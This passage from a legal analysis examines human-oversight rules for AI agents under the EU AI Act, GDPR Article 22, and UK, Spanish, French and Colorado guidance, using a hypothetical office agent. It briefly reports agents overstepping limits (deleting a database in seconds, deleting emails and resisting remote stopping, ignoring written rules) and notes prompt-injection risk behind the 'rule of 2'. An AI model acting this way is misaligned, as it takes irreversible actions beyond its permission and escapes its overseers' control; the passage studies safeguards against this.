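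The wording of Article 26 suggests that deployers must carry out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to follow the instructions and makes no exception for the parts on oversight, which Article 13 requires the instructions to include. It also refers to paragraph 3, which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the instructions require a recruiter to approve emails, the deployer can choose which recruiter does so and at what time of day, but the quoted wording would make little sense if the deployer could also choose to have nobody approve them.

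VDE likewise lists implementing oversight measures among the deployer's tasks under Article 26(3), and a guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, states that the deployer must implement the measures the provider supplies. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that assess credit or insurance risks, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, that assessment must cover the oversight measures implemented in accordance with the instructions for use.

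Gardhouse and her co-authors are probably wrong about the deployer's duty, but they have identified a real weakness in it, which is that the duty is only as definite as the provider's instructions. An authority can check whether a firm has followed the instruction "Hold every rejection email until a recruiter has approved it", but "Maintain appropriate human oversight of significant outputs" leaves the firm to decide almost everything. A vendor that advertises its agent's independence has a commercial reason to write the vaguer instruction. A vendor worried about liability may instead demand approval of everything, knowing that its customers will ignore the demand. The notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among those the Commission planned to develop during 2026, and these could usefully set out how specific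 the instructions have to be.

The firm may add stricter approvals of its own, such as a second signature on large payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but a European deployer that did this against the provider's instructions would breach Article 26(1), however well the agent had performed. The provider would have to permit the relaxation in the instructions.

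The firm also cannot rely on the instructions if it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk in the Act's defined sense. Article 26(5) then requires the firm, as deployer, to suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. If the firm notices that the agent is rejecting older applicants because of their age, it cannot keep using the agent on the ground that the vendor required no approval.

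### Stop buttons, rollback and rules set in advance

Assigning an overseer does little good if the tools in paragraph 4 do not work on agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether two of them would. An emergency switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if somebody has anticipated those events, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause harm that nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. More generally, the paper calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and always halt or reverse it.

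The criticism of switches applies mainly to automatic ones. Paragraph 4 requires a stop button that a person can press for any reason, including one that nobody listed in advance. But the person still has to notice the problem, and the agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete a database. Stopping a system can also leave a job half done, and it doesn't help applicants who have already been wrongly rejected.

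The criticism of rollback is stronger. Article 14 gives the overseer a power to "reverse" the output, but no design can let the overseer reverse an email that the applicant has already read. The provider has to rely on the other powers in the list, which means acting before the output takes effect. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the provider may not understand the agent well enough to do this, because companies that supply the underlying models do not have to disclose enough about how the models behave.

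In reply, Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux suggest in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can exercise much of their oversight before the agent starts. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation, and the agent works within it. The person later compares the records with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round.

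Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. Reviewing each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent. A monthly summary would come too late if the agent had forwarded an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or had quietly declined so many meetings with one student that the student no longer had a supervisor. An agenda could protect unpublished work and student supervision from the start, and require the agent to hand over when uncertain.

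The paper argues that this is compatible with Article 14(4). If the records are easy to compare with the agenda, overseers can understand and monitor the agent. If the agenda gives reasons as well as rules, overseers can interpret what the agent did. They can override or stop the agent partly because they can change the agenda, and partly because tripwires and hand-offs bring in a person during the work.

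For irreversible actions, protection depends almost entirely on the tripwires and hand-offs. Changing the agenda after the manuscript has gone out protects only the next manuscript. The agenda therefore has to identify in advance which messages the agent must not send alone, which amounts to action-tiered approval. The proposal answers the objection that nobody can review everything, but someone still has the difficult job of deciding which actions need review.

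The agent also has to follow the agenda. The paper distinguishes failures of the person, who may write an incomplete agenda or neglect to read the records, from failures of the technology, which may be unable to represent the agenda or may let the agent ignore it. It describes disobedience as the best-documented failure in agents already in use. This is a good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the model. For example, a bank account that rejects transfers above €10,000 enforces that limit even if the agent ignores a prompt telling it not to pay more. VDE similarly advises providers to build in constraints that the system cannot override.

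The deployer would be mainly responsible for the agenda under Articles 26(1) and 26(2), while Article 14 would require the provider to supply software that can follow one. The paper leaves open whether writing an agenda could substantially modify the system and so make the deployer its provider under Article 25. That would be unfortunate because it would penalise the firms that take oversight most seriously.

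The paper acknowledges that written agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", with good paperwork and no effect on what the agent does. Employers also have to provide time for the work. According to the paper, the record of existing agents indicates that they do not yet meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. If such oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, it argues, companies should defer deploying them until they meet those conditions. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

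### The draft standard on human oversight

Providers were expecting a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, to answer many of these questions. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show themselves that they meet the requirements.

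The standard for Article 14 was originally part of prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, and many guides, including those of VDE and AESIA, still describe it that way. The committee has since divided the draft. The entry for prEN 18229-1 in the *AI trustworthiness framework* of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) now has the subtitle "Logging". That draft reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in the entry. It is not yet harmonised.

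The draft European standard now covers human oversight in a new part, prEN 18229-3. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered this part in March 2026, when ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still listed its subject as both transparency and human oversight. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only human oversight. DIN published it on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. Nannini and colleagues reported that the standards as a whole were targeted for late 2026, and that some delayed drafts could be published directly after a positive vote. Until the EU cites the final version, a provider that follows the draft gets no presumption of compliance.

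The contents list of prEN 18229-3 names three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It does not list prior approval, but an alert that pauses the agent until somebody responds would have the same effect, so a provider may be able to treat approval as alert-triggered intervention. The only heading that plainly describes a barrier is in the part on biometric identification and covers the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". This matches Article 14, where only paragraph 5 makes the deployer wait before acting.

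Under other headings, the draft addresses problems that agents raise, including the time available to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. It treats "disregard", "override" and "reverse" as separate functions with their own requirements, which should make it harder for a provider to offer a reverse button for actions that cannot be reversed. It also sets conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and limits the risk that may remain when the provider does so. According to the British listing, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will affect deployers mostly through the instructions they receive.

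### Spain's advice to validate each action

AESIA's guide goes furthest towards prior approval. The agency developed it through Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which companies and authorities try out the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it after the Omnibus.

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It advises against relying on intervention afterwards, because some effects on fundamental rights are difficult to reverse. Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, there must be a way to deactivate the system immediately, and the system should record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided.

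The guide works through two examples. In the first, an AI system proposes the next dose for an insulin pump, and a doctor confirms or adjusts it before the patient refills the pump. In the second, a system proposes an amount of aid for each family that applies, and an official validates every award. AESIA also suggests testing whether the overseer catches errors by using a "forced error" mode, in which the system is made to propose a wrong dose or amount.

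AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy for its use case, while the provider supplies the technical means for each level. The deployer's choice has to be subject to Article 26(1). If the instructions for the insulin system require a doctor's approval, a hospital cannot decide that checking the doses afterwards is enough.

The recommendation is stricter than anything in paragraphs 1 to 4, and it fits the two examples much better than it fits a general agent. The insulin system and the aid system each propose one kind of decision, and every decision affects somebody's health or income. Taken literally, the advice would require a person to validate the office agent's summary as well as its rejection email. AESIA gives this advice because some effects are difficult to reverse, which is a reason to require approval for the email but not for the summary.

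## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions about individuals

The AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, while the GDPR has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers the office agent regardless of how the vendor described it in its brochure. Unlike the AI Act, it places the main duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which in the example is the firm. The vendor usually acts only as the firm's processor.

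An agent's autonomy does not change this. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (a separate body from AESIA), treats an agent as a means by which an organisation processes data. The Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for highly autonomous agents with broad access to their systems, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

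### The three conditions

Article 22(1) gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) divided this rule into three conditions, all of which must be met.

First, Article 22 requires a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU reads it broadly. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An agent can therefore make a decision by taking an action, such as closing an account, even if it never records a conclusion about the customer.

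Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. A person's real involvement takes it outside the article.

Third, the decision must have serious enough effects. A legal effect changes somebody's rights, as when a company cancels their contract. For other effects, the AEPD relies on guidelines that EU data protection authorities drew up in 2017. Under these, the decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them or, in the most extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against them. The AEPD's example of an agent that makes no such decision is one that finds events online and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests.

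Although Article 22 is worded as a "right", the CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Unless an exception applies, the firm may take such a decision only if a person has a real part in it before it takes effect. To that extent, Article 22 is a prior approval rule already in force, although it does not mention approval.

### The exceptions and their safeguards

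Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the controller to adopt suitable safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights. Paragraph 4 sets stricter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

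These safeguards mostly apply after the decision. An applicant can contest a rejection only once it has been made, and nothing in paragraph 3 requires the rejection to be delayed. The applicant also has to learn that software made the decision and then ask for human intervention, which many people will never do.

The words "at least" in paragraph 3 leave room for safeguards beyond those listed. If a firm relies on consent to let an agent take an irreversible decision, a later review is hardly a "suitable" safeguard, and the firm may need a person to check the decision beforehand. This is a reasonable reading, but a court could reply that the legislature listed the minimum safeguards and did not include prior approval.

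### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who share certain characteristics and supplies the resulting score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

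The Hesse data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that calculating a person's score could itself be a decision under Article 22 where another company "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. It interpreted the concept of a decision as broad enough to include the calculation of a score. In assessing the score's effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

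The CJEU's main concern was a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, a person refused a loan could not get an explanation of it from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have taken no decision. The bank would have taken a decision but generally could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

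As a result, SCHUFA's scoring was itself unlawful unless an exception applied. The only possible basis for an exception was a German statute on scoring, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

A later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but a company could show how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which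 weighs the competing interests.

Explaining a decision will be harder for agents than for credit scores. A language model's written reasons for ranking someone last may not describe what produced the ranking, and a second run may rank the applicants differently. The AEPD recommends recording the inputs, the intermediate data and the model's settings so that somebody can repeat the decision. With such a record, the firm could change one fact in a CV, run the ranking several times and see whether the applicant's rank changes. That would come close to the explanation the CJEU suggested.

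### Early steps in an agent's chain

After SCHUFA, an earlier step in a chain can be the decision, rather than the last one. Suppose 200 people apply for a job. An agent scores them all and passes the top 20 to a recruiter, who reads those applications carefully and chooses one. Nobody has looked at the other 180, so the scoring decided their cases, even if the recruiter later approves the whole batch of rejection emails. Requiring approval only before the emails are sent would be too late for those applicants.

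The reasoning in SCHUFA may not extend to every agent, because the case involved three parties. One company produced the score and another used it, and neither could or would explain the refusal to the applicant. The office agent scores and rejects applicants for a single controller, which cannot shift responsibility to another company. A court would probably treat the whole chain as one decision and ask whether anyone had a real part in it, but the result for the 180 applicants is the same.

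SCHUFA matters more when an agent uses a score from outside the firm, such as a fraud rating from a specialist company. If the agent closes accounts almost automatically when the rating is bad, the specialist company may itself be making the decision, and would then need its own exception under Article 22(2).

A step can influence an outcome without being a decision. If an agent miscopies a date from a CV, the applicant may be rejected as a result, but nobody relies on the date as a judgement about the applicant. A CV summary is harder to classify, because a recruiter who reads only the agent's two-line summary relies on it heavily and cannot see what it left out. A court could treat the summary as a decision under the CJEU's broad definition, but the SCHUFA case does not require it to.

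A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. The same ranking could therefore count as a decision at a firm whose recruiters almost always follow it, but not at one whose recruiters often depart from it. The firm can measure how often its recruiters follow the ranking, but the vendor cannot know this when it sells the software. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a ranking tool is high-risk regardless of how often recruiters overrule it.

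### What counts as a real human part

For a decision to fall outside Article 22, the 2017 guidelines require meaningful oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change it. Otherwise, any company could avoid the article by having someone click to approve each decision.

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL), likewise says that human intervention must be real and effective and must influence the final decision. Purely formal or automatic validation is not enough. The note attributes this test to SCHUFA, but the CJEU did not set it there. The Wiesbaden court had asked about an automated score, so the CJEU took the automation as given and did not examine what a bank employee would have to do for the intervention to count.

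The AEPD gives the most practical list of what to check. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and enough training to assess both the decision and the system. They must be free from pressure to agree with the system, and must not simply defer to it. They also need enough time for each decision and relevant information, including facts the system did not consider.

Many approval screens would fail this test. Suppose a recruiter has 60 rejections to process before lunch and sees only a name, a rank and a "confirm" button for each. The recruiter has the authority to refuse but lacks the information and the time, so the agent is still making the decisions. Adding the CV and the reasons for the ranking would help only if the recruiter reads them.

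In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and applied Article 22.

The case also illustrates the GDPR's requirement that controllers be able to demonstrate their compliance, so a firm that relies on human involvement should keep evidence of it. Useful evidence would include how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the agent. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, since the agent may be right most of the time. Planting deliberate errors in the system's output, as AESIA suggests, would be a better test.

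The AEPD also warns against blaming the supervisor for failures caused by the system's design. A tired recruiter who misses one unfair rejection among 60 has made a mistake, but the firm decided how many rejections the recruiter had to review.

### The office agent's five actions

The rejection email in item (c) is the clearest case of a decision covered by Article 22. Nobody saw the email before it went out, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. Recital 71 also lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" among its examples.

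The firm would struggle to find an exception. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist before it can enter into a contract, but a firm of 80 people with a few dozen applicants can read the CVs itself. Consent is also a weak basis, because applicants who need the job can rarely refuse freely. Article 22 therefore requires somebody at the firm to take a real part in the rejection before the agent sends it.

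The account closure in item (e) may also fall under Article 22 if the customer is an individual, since the article does not protect companies. Closing the account probably ends a contract, which is a legal effect, and a suspicion of fraud is a judgement about the person's behaviour. Recital 71 mentions laws that authorise automated decisions to monitor fraud, but the firm needs such a law to apply to it, and its own terms of service do not qualify. The firm could argue that the closure is necessary to perform the contract, though this is doubtful if an employee could look at the case the same day.

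A better arrangement would let the agent suspend the account for a few hours and leave closing it to a person. A short suspension may not affect the customer significantly, but one that blocks an urgent payment or lasts for weeks probably does. The firm should limit how long a suspension can last without a person's decision.

The €40,000 payment in item (b) does not trigger Article 22, because the supplier is a company and the agent has not made a decision about an individual. The amount makes no difference. If the agent had refused to pay a freelancer's invoice, the article might apply, even for a much smaller sum.

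Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the deletion in item (d), though there is an argument that it does. Customers might lose their only proof of a purchase or a guarantee, and the CJEU's broad concept of a decision covers acts that affect people in many ways. But Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and the agent destroyed a file that happened to contain information about all the customers, without assessing any of them or choosing between them. Article 22 might have applied if the agent had picked out particular customers' records and deleted them because it judged their claims worthless.

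The summary in item (a) resembles the AEPD's example. It raises an issue only if the report is about a person and somebody relies on the summary to decide that person's case.

### Spanish and French advice on agents

For actions outside Article 22, the AEPD relies on the controller's general duty to manage risks to people. An agent that emails a file to the wrong address may expose personal data without making a decision about anyone. The AEPD asks controllers to address such actions from the design stage, including by making some of them reversible.

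It goes on to recommend checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, especially before sensitive actions. It lists four groups of candidates:

- high-impact actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or taking a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments as examples;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
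- actions for which the user has set a limit, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The AEPD also recommends adjusting the agent's autonomy for each use, from free execution where risk and impact are low to mandatory human intervention where they are high. Together with the checkpoints, this is a form of action-tiered approval. It would apply to items (b), (c) and (d), including the payment that Article 22 does not cover.

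However, the AEPD presents these as measures controllers could adopt. Its guidance also cannot extend the GDPR to actions that involve no personal data. The list is too broad to follow literally, because a person would have to approve every message the agent sends, including a note confirming a meeting room.

The "rule of 2" in the same guidance takes a different approach, under which an agent should never do all three of these things without supervision: process unchecked input, access sensitive information, and take actions automatically. Otherwise, an outsider could hide instructions in a message and make the agent leak or destroy what it can access. The rule began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and Meta and others later adapted it to agents.

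The AEPD spells out what follows for each permitted pair:

- An agent that reads unchecked input and can reach sensitive information must not take any action with an effect inside or outside the organisation without human supervision.
- An agent that can reach sensitive information and act automatically needs guarantees that the information it works with is secure and intact.
- An agent that reads unchecked input and acts automatically must not have access to sensitive or personal data.

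The office agent breaks the rule because it reads CVs from strangers, has access to the customer archive, and sends emails and deletes files without asking. The firm could fix this by having people supervise the agent's actions, by cutting off its access to the archive, or by giving it only files the firm has checked. The rule therefore doesn't always require human supervision, and when it does, the requirement covers a reply about opening hours as much as a €40,000 payment. The rule would not have protected the archive if the agent had read only the firm's own files and misunderstood an instruction. The AEPD describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a starting point for analysis.

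CIANum and CNIL come closer to grading actions. They suggest classifying what an agent can do on each connected service by risk, based on whether the action reads, changes, deletes or sends data and whether the data concern matters such as money or health. Depending on the risk level, a person may have to intervene before the agent acts. Users could also choose which actions need their approval, and a "kill switch" would let them stop the agent at any time. They cite a technology company employee whose agent deleted many of her work emails and who had difficulty stopping it remotely.

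The note says such a classification "can be useful" but does not claim that the GDPR already requires one. Its summary lists mandatory human validation of the most critical decisions among the legal changes that agents will require. The note also calls for sector-specific recommendations on when an agent's processing falls under Article 22 and how people should supervise it.

### Data protection by design and impact assessments

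Two other articles of the GDPR could support action tiers even when no decision is made about a person. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires the controller to build in appropriate measures both when it chooses its technology and while it uses it, taking account of the state of the art, the cost, and the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk, and the assessment must include the measures planned to address that risk.

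Both articles apply to processing operations, which are smaller than a whole AI system and usually larger than a single action. The office agent's recruitment work is one operation and its handling of customer accounts is another. The AEPD therefore asks the controller to set, justify and document the agent's autonomy for each operation, and notes that the same agent may need an impact assessment for some uses but not others. Assessing each operation separately suits a general agent much better than giving everything it does a single classification.

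Article 35 also covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It requires an impact assessment when a company bases significant decisions about people on a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of them, even if the decisions are not based "solely" on automated processing. If a firm that ranks job applicants automatically has a recruiter make the final choice, Article 22 may not apply, but the firm may still have to assess the ranking and explain how the recruiter will catch its mistakes.

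Article 25 most strongly supports an approval tier for deletions. The GDPR requires controllers to protect personal data against accidental loss and destruction, and an agent that can wipe the only copy of a customer archive creates this risk. Requiring a person to approve such deletions adds almost no burden because they are rare. If the firm has considered the danger and done nothing, an authority could reasonably find a breach.

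The firm could instead reduce the risk with a daily backup, a 30-day recycle bin or an account without permission to delete, any of which may be more reliable than approval by a distracted employee. Much like Article 14 of the AI Act, Article 25 requires a result but lets the firm choose the method. It can require a firm to take some precaution before an irreversible action, but only in unusual cases will prior approval be the only one that works.

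Under a narrow rule in Article 25(2), the controller's measures must by default prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An agent should not, for example, publish a customer's profile on the open web without the customer's involvement. Publication triggers the rule, whatever class of software carries it out, but the person who must intervene is the one whose data are at stake, not a supervisor at the firm.

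None of this helps with a supplier payment if the supplier is a company and the invoice names only a contact in its accounts department, because the risk is to the firm's money, which the GDPR does not protect. The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 or 35 is also half that for breaching Article 22, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

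The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the part on data, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a right into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Its version would also have specified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The UK went further by replacing its own Article 22 altogether, but the Commission's change would still have mattered to the 80-person firm. It would have removed the main argument against an automated rejection under the contract exception, which is that somebody could easily have read the CVs.

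The member states resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. In March, the European digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed them. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal of what it called a proposal to "weaken" a key safeguard.

The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes on pseudonymised data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but none to Article 22. This suggests that the earlier removal survived, though a short news summary is not conclusive.

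Some of the Council's other changes would affect agents. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new article would allow companies to rely on their legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI systems. Safeguards and a right to object would apply to such processing whatever its legal basis. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The loss of the customer archive would probably count as a breach, but the firm might no longer have to report it if the contents were fairly harmless.

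Parliament has not yet adopted a position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to do so in February 2027, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiating only after Parliament adopts its position, and the Commission's wording on Article 22 could return during those talks. Until the three agree, the current article applies, and the firm needs a person to take a real part in rejecting the applicant.

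## Decision-based oversight rules in the UK, the United States and Canada

In the UK, the firm's agent could usually reject the applicant without anyone approving the email first. UK law applies to the same kind of decision as the EU's Article 22, but it mostly relies on rights the applicant can use afterwards. Colorado, California and Canada also regulate decisions about people, and each provides for human involvement at a different point.

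### The UK's replacement for Article 22

After leaving the EU, the UK kept a version of the GDPR, known as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A covers a "significant decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test is close to the EU's, but the EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK allows them if no restriction applies and the controller has safeguards in place. Article 22C requires the same three safeguards as the EU, including human intervention on request, and adds information about the decision.

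All four safeguards operate after the decision. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the controller up to a month to act on a request, and two more months if the request is complex, by which time the firm may have filled the job.

Both restrictions in Article 22B could apply to the office agent. One concerns sensitive data. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. CVs often mention a disability or a post in a trade union. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, also warns that an agent may infer sensitive data and use it even when its purpose does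 not involve any. An agent that ranks CVs could therefore make a prohibited decision without anyone at the firm intending it. The firm would avoid this problem if a recruiter took a real part in each rejection.

The other restriction is that a controller cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests" for a solely automated significant decision. These are pre-approved purposes, including crime prevention, for which a controller need not weigh the effect on individuals. If the firm lets its agent close accounts on suspicion of fraud, it therefore needs another legal basis, probably the ordinary legitimate interests test, which requires it to weigh the effect on the customer.

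Article 22D gives the government unusually wide powers to change these rules by regulation, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A minister can specify when human involvement counts as meaningful and which kinds of decision have significant effects. The minister can also add safeguards and specify "how and when" a controller must carry them out. A regulation could perhaps require a bank to offer human intervention before it closes an account. That would be the most direct route in UK data protection law to prior approval of a particular act. Such a regulation would still cover only significant decisions about individuals, so it would exclude the supplier payment and probably the deletion.

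The same Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. The police can skip the safeguards when, for example, applying them would prejudice an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They must do this even if the person affected, who may not know about the decision, hasn't asked for a review. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it, so a decision seems not to count if an official could have intervened but never did.

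### What the UK regulator expects of a human reviewer

The fullest account of the UK test is ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published in draft on 31 March. It says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
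- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must also be involved before the controller applies the decision to anyone. In one ICO example of adequate involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager then reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

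The guidance distinguishes this "human involvement" from "human intervention", the review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. The reviewer needs much the same skills and authority in both cases. If a firm describes either arrangement as "human in the loop", a rejected applicant can't tell whether someone took part in the decision or will review it only on request.

Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. However, the ICO excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a website that accepts some payment cards and refuses others. The human made the decision when setting the rule. If the firm tells its agent to close any account with three unpaid invoices, the agent may only be applying the firm's decision, but an agent told to close accounts that look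 fraudulent has to evaluate each customer and makes the decision itself.

This distinction is sensible for payment cards but awkward for agents. A crude fixed rule can fall outside the safeguards while a more careful evaluation triggers them, even though the customer loses the account either way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that firms write rules in advance, but under this distinction such rules would replace human involvement in individual cases only where they leave the agent nothing to judge.

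The draft guidance allows a tiered arrangement, in which a firm could let the agent invite applicants to interview but send every proposed rejection to a recruiter. The rejections would then fall outside the rules on automated decisions, provided the recruiter was meaningfully involved. The firm would have to do this only where one of the restrictions in Article 22B would otherwise prohibit the decision.

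Many employers may not realise that these rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

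The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

There is no final UK guidance on agents either. According to the January report, a user can authorise an agent to make purchases up to a set amount and require it to ask permission above that. This is a small example of action-tiered approval, but the report presents it as a feature of current products. The ICO's *Next steps* tells readers not to treat the report as guidance or as an explanation of what the regulator expects.

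On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the call as non-binding. Five of its 30 requests for evidence concern automated decisions. One request is about how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). This is a good question because the ICO's test requires human involvement before the controller applies "the decision", which may be an early step rather than the rejection email, as under the EU's Article 22. The ICO has been firmer about responsibility. Its official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

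### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado moved towards a decision-based trigger in 2026. Its 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems from February 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state postponed the Act to 30 June 2026, and the Act met industry criticism and a federal legal challenge. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, before the Act took effect.

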